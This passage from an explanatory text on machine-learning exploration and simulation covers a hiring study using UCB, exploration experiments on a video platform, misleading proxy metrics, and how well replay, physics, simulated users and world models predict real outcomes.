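A company screening job applicants faces the lender's problem with far more features to consider. The hiring study cited earlier tested UCB on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American firm. The firm's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their files, and the firm hired about one in ten of the people they interviewed.

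The researchers trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017. Each model then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, selecting as many as the recruiters had. The *static* model never changed after its initial training. The *updating* model retrained after every 100 applicants on the results of those it had chosen. The UCB model also retrained, but it added a bonus to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired:

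1.96 × √((*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)).

Here *x* lists the applicant's features, *x̄* lists the average of each feature, and *V* measures how much the training data vary in each direction. Like the distance scores in the previous section, the bonus is highest for applicants whose combination of features is rare in the data.

*Hiring as Exploration* appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026, and some of its figures differ from those in a February 2021 draft. In the table, *hiring yield* is the share of selected applicants whom the firm would hire after an interview.

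| | Black and Hispanic share, draft | Black and Hispanic share, published | Hiring yield, draft | Hiring yield, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 10% | 10% |
| Static model | 2% | – | 24% | – |
| Updating model | 5% | 4.2% | 35% | 32% |
| UCB model | 24% | 24.3% | 33% | 27% |

The figures for the static model come from the 2021 draft. The published comparison uses the updating model, although according to the paper, firms commonly train a model once and leave it unchanged.

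The draft and the published version both support the main finding, that UCB found better candidates than the recruiters did while interviewing more than twice the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. Retraining the model without exploration also raised the yield, but cut that share by more than half. Over the sixteen months studied, UCB's yield was five points below the retrained model's in the published figures, compared with two points in the draft. Exploration might lead to a higher yield later, but the study was too short to show this.

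The researchers did not program UCB to favour any group. Its bonus depended on education, work history and other features as well as race and gender. When the researchers removed race and gender from the models, UCB still selected a higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. The bonuses shrink as the model learns, so the increase would not last if the additional applicants proved weaker.

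The study used old records, so no algorithm chose a real interviewee. The records also had selective labels, since only interviewed applicants had outcomes. The yields for the two published models are therefore importance-weighted estimates. Recruiters interviewed about one applicant in twenty, so a typical applicant's weight would be about 20, as in the lender's trial. The estimates are probably least reliable for the unusual applicants whom UCB prefers, since recruiters interviewed few people like them.

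The missing labels also changed how the models learned. *Hiring as Exploration* gives the example of a UCB model that selects 50 theatre graduates for interviews when the recruiters interviewed only five. A live system would learn from all 50, but the test could supply results for only five. The model would therefore remain uncertain about theatre graduates and select more of them in the next round than it would have in live use. Likewise, the test may overstate how many applicants from under-represented groups a live system would keep choosing.

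Unlike the lender, the analysts had to estimate the propensities, using the files of applicants the recruiters had picked. This works only if the recruiters knew nothing relevant that the data omit, which is plausible because they never met the applicants and worked from standardised forms. The researchers could check this assumption because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If strict recruiters had been spotting talent that the data didn't show, the applicants they picked should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among the borderline applicants who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high UCB scores were more likely to be hired. This comparison uses no guessed labels, but it covers only people whom some recruiter was willing to interview.

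All of these results use the firm's own hiring decisions as the measure of quality. If its managers undervalued some applicants at interview, even a model that explored perfectly would learn to undervalue them.

### Measuring exploration on a video platform

A recommendation service can try things with far less harm than an employer can, since a poor suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a user's time. However, the benefit is hard to measure. The usual tool is an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns users to an old or a new version of the system and compares how they behave. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests often show that exploration has no effect or a harmful one. Users on the new version receive unfamiliar videos, which they may enjoy less at first. When some of those videos turn out to be good, the system recommends them to everybody,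 including users on the old version, so the benefit doesn't show up as a difference between the two groups.

Su and colleagues at Google prevented this leak by splitting the videos as well as the users. On a short-video platform with billions of users, they assigned one set of users and one set of videos to each version, and users could see only the videos assigned to their version. They usually kept each creator's videos in the same set. The proportions also had to match, so that 5% of users would explore 5% of the videos, for example. If 5% of users had explored the entire catalogue, each new video would have received so little attention that little would have changed.

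The exploring version reserved some places in each user's feed for videos that were new or had received little attention. Once a video had enough positive reactions, it had to compete normally. The researchers counted only its later reactions, to exclude views that came from the reserved places.

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Change in the number of videos above this level |
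|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The increase of roughly 50% at the three higher levels suggests that the platform had been overlooking videos at every level of popularity, including some that would become very popular. The difference between the two sides also grew over time, which Su and colleagues attribute to creators producing more successful videos when the system was exploring. A log of past recommendations could not have shown this effect, because it involves videos that did not yet exist.

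Having more successful videos helps the platform only if users are better off. In a separate four-week test, the researchers randomly hid part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied daily users (as predicted by a model of survey answers) fell, and the fall grew over the four weeks and was roughly proportional to how much the catalogue had shrunk. The claim that exploration improves satisfaction combines the two experiments. The first enlarged the catalogue and the second shrank it, so the benefit of enlarging it is inferred. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could level off once the catalogue is large enough.

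They also tried Thompson sampling, using a Bayesian last layer to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. The ordinary system ranks videos by the predicted chance that the user will watch to the end. The new version replaced each prediction with a random draw from the range of plausible values, so a video with an uncertain prediction sometimes reached the top. To save computing time, the engineers recalculated the uncertainty once per training run instead of after every view. In a six-week A/B test on 0.3% of traffic per version, positive reactions to recent videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent they were. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so in this case exploration did no visible short-term harm. The test split only the users, so it could not measure any growth in the catalogue.

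A video can also fail because the system showed it to the wrong people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, added a filter to a similar platform at Google that decides which users should see a new video. It keeps a running estimate of the share of viewers whom the video satisfies, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and withholds the video from a user if

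predicted satisfaction of this user < μ − 2σ.

For example, suppose 4 of a video's first 10 viewers liked it. If the system started with no information about the video, the cut-off is about 14%, so the system may show it to almost anyone. After 40 likes from 100 viewers, the cut-off is about 30%, and the system stops showing the video to people who are unlikely to enjoy it. In a live test, the filter reduced exploratory showings by 20%, while the number of videos the main system could recommend grew by 10%. Some of the earlier exploratory showings had evidently gone to people whose reactions revealed little about a video's appeal.

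### When outcomes arrive late

A system learns from exploration only about the outcomes it measures. Many important outcomes arrive too late to guide the next decision, so engineers use a *proxy*, an earlier signal that they hope will predict the outcome. A lender might look at whether borrowers make their first payment on time. If people in group B often pay the first instalment late but repay in full, a lender relying on this proxy would end a trial that was about to succeed.

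Lee and colleagues found a proxy of this kind in an online marketplace that chose among about five versions of a phone notification. The company wanted purchases or other *conversions* within 30 days, but trained its system on a signal from the same day. Users who showed the signal were more likely to convert. But across the messages, the correlation between the signal and conversions was about −0.8, so messages that did better on the signal tended to do worse on conversions.

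People who click on a message can be more likely to buy than those who don't, even when the message with more clicks produces fewer sales. Suppose a playful message attracts many curious clicks, while a plain reminder attracts a few serious ones. Clicking predicts buying for both messages, but the playful one leads to fewer sales. A system that learns from clicks will choose the playful message with increasing confidence, and more exploration will only make it settle on the wrong message sooner.

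Five messages are too few to establish a correlation, and Lee and colleagues treat theirs as a warning sign. They reproduced the problem in a simulation where they knew the truth. The proxy had a correlation of 0.77 with the real outcome across individual users, yet choosing actions to maximise it gave results 50% worse than choosing at random. They advise comparing the average proxy and the average outcome for each action before training on the proxy. This comparison requires a log of randomly chosen actions.

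The company later tested a new system with five messages and kept 10% of its decisions random throughout. The researchers used these random decisions to check their choice of proxy on new data, and found that a one-day signal would again have promoted messages that were middling or poor after 25 days. The new system brought no measurable business gain overall, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being too alike among the users who produced most of the conversions. The random decisions thus let the company discover that it had little to gain from choosing among those five messages and would do better to write different ones.

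Waiting for the real outcome slows learning. In another simulation by the same team, when each outcome arrived after a delay of *d* days, the system learned nothing for *d* days. With a delay of 14 days, it had still not settled on the best actions after 60 days. Adding users makes the final estimate more precise but does not shorten the wait for a 30-day outcome.

### What a permanent share of exploration buys

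*Language-model agents*, which carry out tasks by running commands and using tools, produce selective labels when a program screens out tasks as not worth attempting. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that does this. For each task, a search program selects the agent's *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code. Before the agent starts, the gate predicts whether the attempt will earn any credit from an automatic checker.

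The researchers had the results of 288 attempts at 72 tasks, so they could simulate a gate that receives only some of those results. After the gate decided which attempts to skip, they revealed the result of each skipped attempt with probability ε. The table gives the gate's AUC, the chance that it ranks a successful attempt above a failed one.

| Share of skipped attempts tried anyway | AUC |
|---|---|
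| 0% | 0.557 |
| 5% | 0.582 |
| 10% | 0.591 |
| 20% | 0.608 |
| 50% | 0.674 |
| 100% | 0.745 |

Without exploration, the gate was only slightly better than guessing. Trying 10% of the skipped attempts recovered a little under a fifth of the accuracy the gate had lost through missing results. The overall trend is clear, but results varied so much between splits of the tasks that He and colleagues do not claim a difference between neighbouring rows.

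The table also leaves out the time the additional attempts would take. When the gate received every result, it skipped about 68% of attempts. At that rate, running 10% of the skipped attempts would add about seven for every hundred. The agents in the study took between one and about 26 minutes per attempt on average. A company would have to weigh this time against the attempts that a better gate avoids, which the study does not do.

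The gate's developers could have avoided the problem if the search program's relevance scores had predicted success, but these scores had an AUC of 0.435, no better than chance in this sample. A skill can closely match the wording of a task and still not help the agent complete it.

A reward can also fail because of how engineers calculate it. Yuan wanted his model to state accurate probabilities, and tried rewarding each answer it gave by

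1 − (*r* − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to its answer, and *r* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This looks reasonable, since the reward is highest when the stated probability matches the result. But suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and some wrong answer 0.1. Choosing the right answer earns 0.84, and choosing the wrong one earns 0.99. The training method made high-reward answers more likely, so it pushed the model towards mistakes. In one run, accuracy on questions with an ordered scale of answers fell from 63.6% to 11.1%. Using the same formula directly as a penalty on the stated probability, instead of as a reward for choosing an answer, avoided the collapse.

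### Why exploration cannot stop when the world changes

Suppose the lender's trial confirms that group B repays 60% of the time, and the lender ends the trial. Two years later a large employer moves into the area, and the rate rises to 85%. The lender makes no loans to group B, so its records don't show the rise. If group A's repayment rate had fallen instead, the lender would have noticed as soon as the defaults came in.

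A permanent 5% trial would catch the change, but the lender must also discard old records. Suppose it has run the trial for three years and made 540 loans at the 60% rate. If it averages all its records, it will need another 2,160 loans, which take twelve years to make, before the estimate reaches 80%. If it uses only the last twelve months, the estimate reaches 80% after about ten months. With a six-month window this takes about five months, but the estimate then rests on 90 loans and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the lender would be more likely to react to chance variation.

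UCB and Thompson sampling need a similar adjustment. In their basic forms, they give every record equal weight, however old, so their uncertainty shrinks and they almost stop exploring, even if their data is old. Engineers can reduce the weight of records as they age. The uncertainty about an action then rises when the system has not tried it for a while, and the system tries it again.

The hiring study offers some evidence that change makes exploration more valuable. In a simulation summarised in the 2021 draft, the researchers altered one group's chance of being hired partway through the test. Exploration was worth more when the quality of candidates from under-represented groups was changing. The abstract of the published article no longer mentions this result, but the same reasoning appears in the article. If training data are plentiful and nothing changes, a model that only exploits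 may do as well as UCB or better. This could explain the updating model's higher yield over only sixteen months.

A video platform changes constantly because each new video arrives with no history. The lender's situation changes more slowly, and the lender has to decide whether a permanent trial is worth 18,000 a year while group B remains unprofitable. If the group's repayment rate rose to 85%, lending to all of its members would earn that sum back in about two and a half months. The trial is therefore a good investment if such changes are fairly common and last for some time, but a lender that has never lent to the group has no records to judge how common they are.

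## What a simulator can and cannot reveal

A year of trial loans could cost the lender 18,000, while a simulated loan costs almost nothing. Suppose the lender fits a simulator to its own log, in which three of five loans to group B were repaid, and runs it on a million imaginary applicants from that group. About 60% of them repay, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. This precision is misleading, because the simulator only reproduces the repayment rate in those five loans, and simulating more applicants adds no evidence about the real rate.

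A simulator can provide information about an unobserved region only if it contains knowledge that the log lacks. That knowledge can come from data collected in another setting. If the lender built its simulator from a competitor's 10,000 loans to group B, the simulator would return the competitor's repayment rate. The lender would then have to judge whether the competitor's customers resemble its own.

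Physics is another source. A car that brakes hard from speed *v* stops after roughly

*v*² / (2μ*g*),

where μ measures the friction between tyres and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 kilometres an hour, this gives 56 metres on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and 98 metres on a wet one with μ = 0.4, even if no car in the fleet has ever braked that hard in the rain. But somebody has to supply the friction. If an engineer leaves μ at 0.7 for a wet road, the simulated car stops 42 metres too early.

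A simulator is most reliable when it is a copy of a computer program, because the copy follows the same rules as the original. For example, a language-model agent that changes orders in a shop's database can practise on a copy of the database. The copy will respond as the original would, even to a sequence of commands that nobody has tried before. But the copy won't show how a customer would react to the changes.

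### When the tested policy departs from the record

Simulators differ in what they do when the policy under test takes an action that the log does not contain.

| Simulator | Source of its knowledge | Response to an unrecorded action |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | One recording | Everything else continues as recorded |
| Hand-built simulator | Physics and rules that engineers wrote down | The rules give a result, which omits any effect the engineers left out |
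| Simulated user | The text that trained a language model | The model replies, perhaps not as a person would |
| World model | Video or other records, often from many settings | The network predicts a continuation, which may be wrong where its data are thin |

In a driving replay, the tested policy controls one car and every other road user repeats its recorded movements. This works as long as the policy drives exactly as the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 15 metres a second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the tested policy brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the braking car after about 3.7 seconds. A real driver would have slowed down, so the policy's test result includes a crash that would probably not have happened.

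Replay can also make a policy look better than it is. For example, the recorded car may have pushed into a queue, and another driver braked to let it in. If the tested policy waits instead, the other driver still brakes, and the policy gets a gap that would not have opened for it on the road.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how badly replay can fail. They used a planning program to generate new paths for the car in recorded drives. They kept paths that a real car could follow and that put pressure on nearby vehicles but still let those vehicles avoid a collision by driving reasonably. After people checked the selection, 2,636 scenarios remained, each with eight seconds of simulated driving. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, at least one hit the car in 83% of the scenarios. Replay would fail less often on ordinary drives, because the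 researchers chose scenarios that create conflict, but these are the scenarios in which a new policy is most worth testing.

A simulator can instead make the other vehicles react. Many simulators give them a simple rule, such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces such rules with a model trained on recorded traffic, and reports more realistic and varied behaviour. But a tester also needs the traffic to respond when the self-driving car does something unexpected. Zhang and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, lets the traffic model control the self-driving car as well as the vehicles around it, and scores the result by its similarity to the recording. A model can do well on this benchmark by coordinating all the vehicles, without ever having to respond to a car that behaves unexpectedly.

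Some researchers still prefer replay for testing. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its driving model among reactive vehicles but tests it among replayed ones, because either the driving model or the traffic model could cause a poor result in reactive traffic. Replay makes the test easy to repeat, but it can also cause a poor result, as the braking example shows.

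Even if the simulated traffic moves correctly, the images of it can be wrong. *RECAST* (2026) tested one camera-based driving program and found that its driving results changed when the simulator drew the other vehicles differently, even though the program and the method of positioning those vehicles stayed the same. When a driving program steers somewhere new, it views other vehicles from angles that the original cameras may not have recorded, so the simulator has to fill in the missing sides. A crash in such a test might therefore be due to a badly drawn vehicle.

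A hand-built simulator does not depend on a recording, so it can compute a result for any action. Its errors come from what its builders left out or got wrong. Simulators often model contact between objects poorly, and cloth and liquids are difficult to simulate at all. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm failed in all six trials on the real robot.

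Simulated users are common in tests of language-model agents. In the τ-bench test, a customer-service agent has to change a flight booking or return a purchase for a customer played by a second language model. The second model has instructions about what the customer wants and can answer whatever the agent writes. In a replayed conversation, the customer's replies would stop making sense as soon as the agent asked a question that was not in the recording. But the simulated customer's replies reflect the text the model learned from and its training as a helpful assistant, and real customers are often less helpful.

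A world model can likewise continue from any action, but it may continue with whatever usually happens. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) let a person play the video game Minecraft inside several world models, which generated each picture in response to the player's mouse and keyboard. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, an older model, the model filled in large structures that the player had not built. The player completed 5 of 16 tasks in the larger version of Oasis and 14 in the researchers' own model, Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 still had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

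A world model can also repeat the mistake of the stock-trading model described earlier, which predicted that its own trades would succeed because the expert's had. If it learns mostly from recordings of skilled players succeeding, it may predict success whatever the player does. Hafner and colleagues therefore used an unselected sample of recordings to train Dreamer 4 to predict what happens next. They also ensured that the player's task could affect those predictions only through the player's actions.

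World models can draw on far more data than a company's own log. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted Genie 3 to simulate readings from its own cameras and laser sensors. The simulator can generate scenes that Waymo's fleet is very unlikely to record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. It can also continue a recorded drive along a different route. According to Waymo, simulators that only reconstruct a scene from its recording break down visually when the new route is too far from the recorded one.

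One use Waymo gives for the simulator is testing whether its car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. A silent test in a real car cannot determine this, as the cyclist example showed. The simulator gives an answer, but it depends on how the model predicts the other road user would behave. Video of elephants may show how they look and walk, but not how one would react to a driverless car.

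### How small errors add up

A simulator that is almost right about each step can be badly wrong about a long task. A standard result, the *simulation lemma*, limits the damage. Wagenmaker and colleagues state it for a task of *H* steps, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. The simulator and the real environment share the same rewards and starting situation but may differ in what follows an action. Let ε be the largest such difference for any situation and action, measured as the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. If a developer finds the policy that is best in the simulator and uses it in the real environment, then

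real value of that policy ≥ real value of the best possible policy − 2*H*²ε.

In outline, the proof starts from the chance that the simulation departs from reality, which is at most ε at each step and so at most *H*ε over *H* steps. After a departure, the simulated and real rewards can differ by at most *H* in total. The simulator's estimate of any one policy's value is therefore off by at most *H*²ε. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate might be too high by this amount for the selected policy and too low by this amount for the policy that is truly best.

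The table gives the bound for a simulator with ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Highest possible reward | Largest loss the lemma allows | As a share of the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 100% |

At 500 steps, the lemma no longer guarantees anything. An experienced player needs about 24,000 actions to find a diamond in Minecraft. ε would have to be about two in a million to limit the loss on a task that long to 10%.

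The quadratic growth has the same cause as in plain imitation, where one early mistake can spoil every later step. It is also a worst case, and errors may never build up if, for example, a simulated car drifts slightly but the policy keeps steering back to the middle of the lane. A long simulation can therefore be useful even when the lemma offers no guarantee, but that has to be checked some other way.

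More seriously, developers usually do not know ε. Wagenmaker and colleagues assume only that it exists. A developer can compare the simulator's predictions with records held out of its training, but those records cover the same situations and actions as the rest of the log. The lender's simulator would pass this test easily, since it predicts group A's repayments to within about a percentage point. For group B, it predicts 60% when the true rate is 85%, an error of 0.25. The lemma's ε is the largest error, so it is at least 0.25, but the lender cannot discover this from its records.

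Testing a world model one step at a time can also overstate its accuracy. Ke and colleagues note that a model trained to predict the next observation learns from real observations, but in a long simulation it has to predict from its own earlier predictions. A small error then becomes part of the input for the next step, and the input may soon be unlike anything in the training data.

### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

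Developers usually use a simulator to search among many policies, not to evaluate just one. As in offline learning, the search tends to select policies that look better than they are. Suppose 100 actions are equally good, and the simulator's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the action with the highest estimate will typically look about 2.5 better than it is. This overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 actions and about 3.9 with 10,000, so it grows as the search covers more actions.

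In this example the choice does no harm, because all the actions are equally good. But if one of the 100 were truly better than the rest by 1, it would rank first only about 8% of the time. Running each simulation a thousand times would not help, because every run repeats the simulator's errors.

A simulator's errors are usually largest where its builders had the least data. Suppose 90 of the actions are familiar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten are unfamiliar, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The action that looks best will then be one of the unfamiliar ten about 99% of the time. A search in a simulator can thus lead into the unobserved region simply because the estimates there are poor. Ke and colleagues describe the resulting plans as doing well in the model and failing badly in the real environment.

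One remedy is to apply the pessimistic rule from offline learning to the simulator, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each simulated value. The developer could train several world models on the same data and penalise actions on which they disagree. In the example with 90 familiar and ten unfamiliar actions, a penalty of twice the standard deviation reduces the chance of choosing an unfamiliar action from 99% to about 19%. The penalty works only if the uncertainty score is high where the simulator is wrong, and training several models does not guarantee this. Even then, the penalty would not show which of the ten unfamiliar actions were good.

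A developer can get a similar effect without estimating uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues penalised their agent for acting very differently from a policy trained to copy people. Ke and colleagues searched over their model's internal summaries of plans instead of over individual actions. The model had learned to turn such summaries into realistic sequences, so this was meant to keep the plans to situations where its predictions were reliable. Both methods rely on the recorded behaviour being reasonably good, and they make the best action harder to find if nobody in the recordings would have taken it.

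Another remedy is to keep each simulation short. At ε = 0.001, cutting a simulation from 100 steps to ten lowers the lemma's bound from 20 to 0.2. But the shorter simulation leaves out everything after the tenth step, so the developer needs a separate estimate of later rewards. Dreamer 4 started each simulation from a recorded moment and used another part of the network to estimate the later rewards. By starting from many moments, the agent could practise every stage of a task that was far too long to simulate all at once. However, it could practise only in situations that a short simulation could reach from a recorded moment, and an error in the estimate of later rewards could mislead it just as an error in the simulation could.

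*Domain randomisation* deals with settings that the developer does not know. The developer draws a new value for the friction between a robot's fingers and a cup, for example, in every simulated attempt, and may also vary the cup's weight or the lighting. A policy that succeeds across the whole range should succeed in reality if the true values lie within it. But it may be more cautious than necessary, gripping every cup firmly enough for the most slippery case.

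The method fails if reality differs from the simulator in a way that no setting can reproduce. If the simulated cup is rigid and the real one is made of paper, no choice of friction or weight will make the simulated cup crumple. Wagenmaker and colleagues study mismatches of this kind and consider domain randomisation unlikely to work for them. Jiang and colleagues point out that adjusting a simulator's settings does not extend it beyond the domain its builders designed it for.

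The result can also depend heavily on the range. Suppose the lender draws group B's repayment rate at random between 50% and 90% for each simulated year. The average rate is 70%, and at that rate loans lose 50 each on average, so refusing everyone does better than approving everyone. If the lender had chosen a range of 75% to 95%, the average would be 85% and approving everyone would do better. The lender cannot tell from the five old loans which range is right. A policy that made a few loans and continued only if enough borrowers repaid would do better than either refusing or approving everyone, but it would have to make those loans to real people.

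### Checking simulated users against people

The best evidence about a simulator comes from running the same test in simulation and in reality. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this for all 165 airline and retail tasks in τ-bench. They recruited 451 people to play the customers and had 31 language models play the same parts. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It completed more tasks with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

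Differences between the conversations may explain this. People often wrote very short messages and left out details until the agent asked. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. Simulated customers tended to give names and order numbers at the start and, when something went wrong, to suggest another approach instead of complaining. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". An agent that learned to rely on such helpful customers could do much worse with real ones.

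Outside OpenAI's GPT series, Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's general ability and how closely it resembled people when playing a customer. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or people also did not match real people. The agent completed fewer tasks with them than with people, apparently because these models followed the instructions for their role poorly. In a small trial on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told one model about the differences they had found and asked it to behave more like a person. Some habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 100.

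The automatic measure of success also had problems. τ-bench counts a task as complete if the database ends up in the expected state. The people who had played the customers said that 71% of the conversations that failed this check had succeeded, and that a third of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Replacing the simulated customer with a person therefore fixes only part of the benchmark. The people were also paid to act out goals that somebody else had written, and a customer whose parcel was really lost might be even less patient.

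An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) selected 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. A task's level depended on how often an agent had completed it in five attempts with a simulated user. Participants in the United States then tried the same tasks with the same GPT-4o-based agent.

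| Tasks | Success with simulated users | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth-hardest level | 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 50% | 45.2% |

The averages differ by only about five points, but at a typical level the simulated and human results differ by 15. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time has about a one-in-six chance of failing it five times in a row, so a few of the "0%" tasks were probably easier than they looked. The choice of tasks cannot explain the gap at the 60% level. The agent averaged 68% with simulated users across all the retail tasks, so more simulated attempts at the tasks in that level would more likely raise the 60% figure than lower it to 39%.

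The simulated results were also more accurate for some people than for others. The typical gap was 12 points for American participants who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 51% of tasks for the first group and 39% for the second, a difference that a developer who tested only with simulated users would not have discovered. Changing the language model that played the customer also moved the success rate, from 67% to 76% across the full set of retail tasks. A change that large could alter the apparent ranking of two agents if their developers use different simulated users.

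### Checking world models against reality

World models have had some success at ranking robot policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator, Veo, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show as the robot moved, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. For tasks similar to those in the training data, the simulator correctly identified which of eight policies were better, but its predicted success rates were too low. A developer could use such a simulator to choose between two policies, but not to decide whether the better one was reliable enough to sell.

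The researchers also tested situations the policies had never encountered. They edited pictures of the robot's table to change the background, add a soft toy as a distraction, or add an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then set up the same scenes in reality. For their strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractions would matter least and unfamiliar objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, which is encouraging but based on only a handful of conditions. When they compared several policies on unfamiliar objects, all the policies did so badly that there was little difference between them for the simulator to rank.

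The simulated videos also revealed faults. Asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot went for a banana, which was more familiar. In one simulated safety test, it touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers reproduced both dangerous actions with a real robot and props. These examples show that the simulator can find real faults, but they don't establish how many it would miss or wrongly indicate. Each simulation lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere when the robot touched something small.

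Veo's knowledge of unfamiliar objects probably came from its original training on a large collection of videos, since the robot data were not meant to cover them. This was a test of unreached situations, with familiar kinds of robot movement but new objects and backgrounds. Waymo relies on the same kind of knowledge to simulate tornadoes and elephants, but its announcement gives no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones.

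Dreamer 4 passed a different test, in which an agent trained in simulation then played the real game. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play and from practice in the world model, without any practice in Minecraft itself. In 1,000 games of an hour each, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. Another agent, built by adapting an existing vision and language model to copy the same recordings, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice in the world model improved on copying alone, especially for the harder items, so the simulator must have been accurate enough for the agent to learn something useful from it. But the human players in the recordings had already demonstrated each step.

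Hafner and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first controlled test of whether a world model can predict the effects of actions in places where its training data included no actions. Minecraft has an ordinary world of forests and deserts, and two others, the Nether and the End, that look very different. The researchers trained Dreamer 4 on videos from all three, but included the players' mouse and keyboard actions only for the ordinary world. They then tested how well it predicted the effects of actions in the other two. On a scale where 0% is the performance of a model trained with no actions and 100% is that of one trained with all of them, Dreamer 4 scored 76% for how closely individual pixels matched the real video and 80% for how closely the structure of the picture matched.

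The model had evidently learned what a key press does in one world and applied it in another. The result covers only predictions of 16 frames, less than a second of play, and only actions that people had already taken. People had moved, dug and fought in the Nether, and the model's training data included videos of this without the key presses. In an earlier experiment without any Nether videos, the model's predictions from Nether scenes were poor. The lender has no equivalent of those videos, because apart from five old loans it has no record, labelled or not, of what people in group B do with a loan.

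## Using simulation to guide real data collection, and real data to correct the simulator

A simulator built from the lender's five loans cannot show how often people in group B repay, but it can help the lender plan real loans to find out. The lender can simulate a trial thousands of times at a repayment rate of 60% and again at 85%, pick whichever rate is closer to the share of loans repaid in each trial, and count how often it picks the wrong one. With 15 loans, it would mistake a good group for a bad one 6% of the time and a bad group for a good one 22% of the time. With 30 loans, these figures fall to 3% and 9%. If the lender is right about group B, the 30 loans will lose 3,000 on average. Either way, it can add their outcomes to the simulator.

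A developer can alternate between simulation and real trials in this way for as long as a system runs:

1. Find where the simulator is uncertain or has made a wrong prediction.
2. Use the simulator to choose real trials that would settle the question.
3. Run the trials, and update the simulator, the policy or both.
4. Look for the next gap with the updated versions.

Uncertainty scores can help with the first step. The developer can also run the policy that looks best in the simulator and compare the real result with the predicted one. Searching in a simulator tends to find actions whose value the simulator overestimates, so a few real runs will often expose the error, but they won't expose underestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a corridor is blocked, the robot never enters it, just as the lender never lends to group B.

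*Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration* (Danihelka, 2009) used an optimistic model to guide real exploration. A program had to find the shortest route through a maze of 3,277 squares, starting with a known route of 217 steps. Its model assumed that a move would have the same effect in an unvisited square as it had elsewhere, so it predicted no walls until the program hit one. Before each real step, the program simulated ten short journeys with the model. If one of them rejoined the known route nearer the goal, the program had a possible shortcut to try.

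With imaginary journeys of at most three moves, Danihelka's program found the shortest route, 203 steps long, after 2,830 real steps. A program that treated every untried move as promising needed 19,673. The main difference was that Danihelka's program visited only 523 squares, compared with 3,201. It also tried an average of fewer than two of the four possible moves per visited square, while the other program tried nearly all. Such short journeys could have missed the best route, and Danihelka had to supply the first route to show the program where the goal was. The "real" maze was also a computer program, and its rules suited the optimistic model well.

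### Separating data collection from learning

*Collect & Infer* (Riedmiller, Springenberg and colleagues, 2021) proposes treating data collection and learning as two processes connected by a shared memory. One process acts in the environment and stores every situation, action and result, and the other learns a policy from these records. A developer can then ask separately which learning method produces the best policy from a fixed set of records, and what is the smallest set of records that would lead a given learning method to the best policy.

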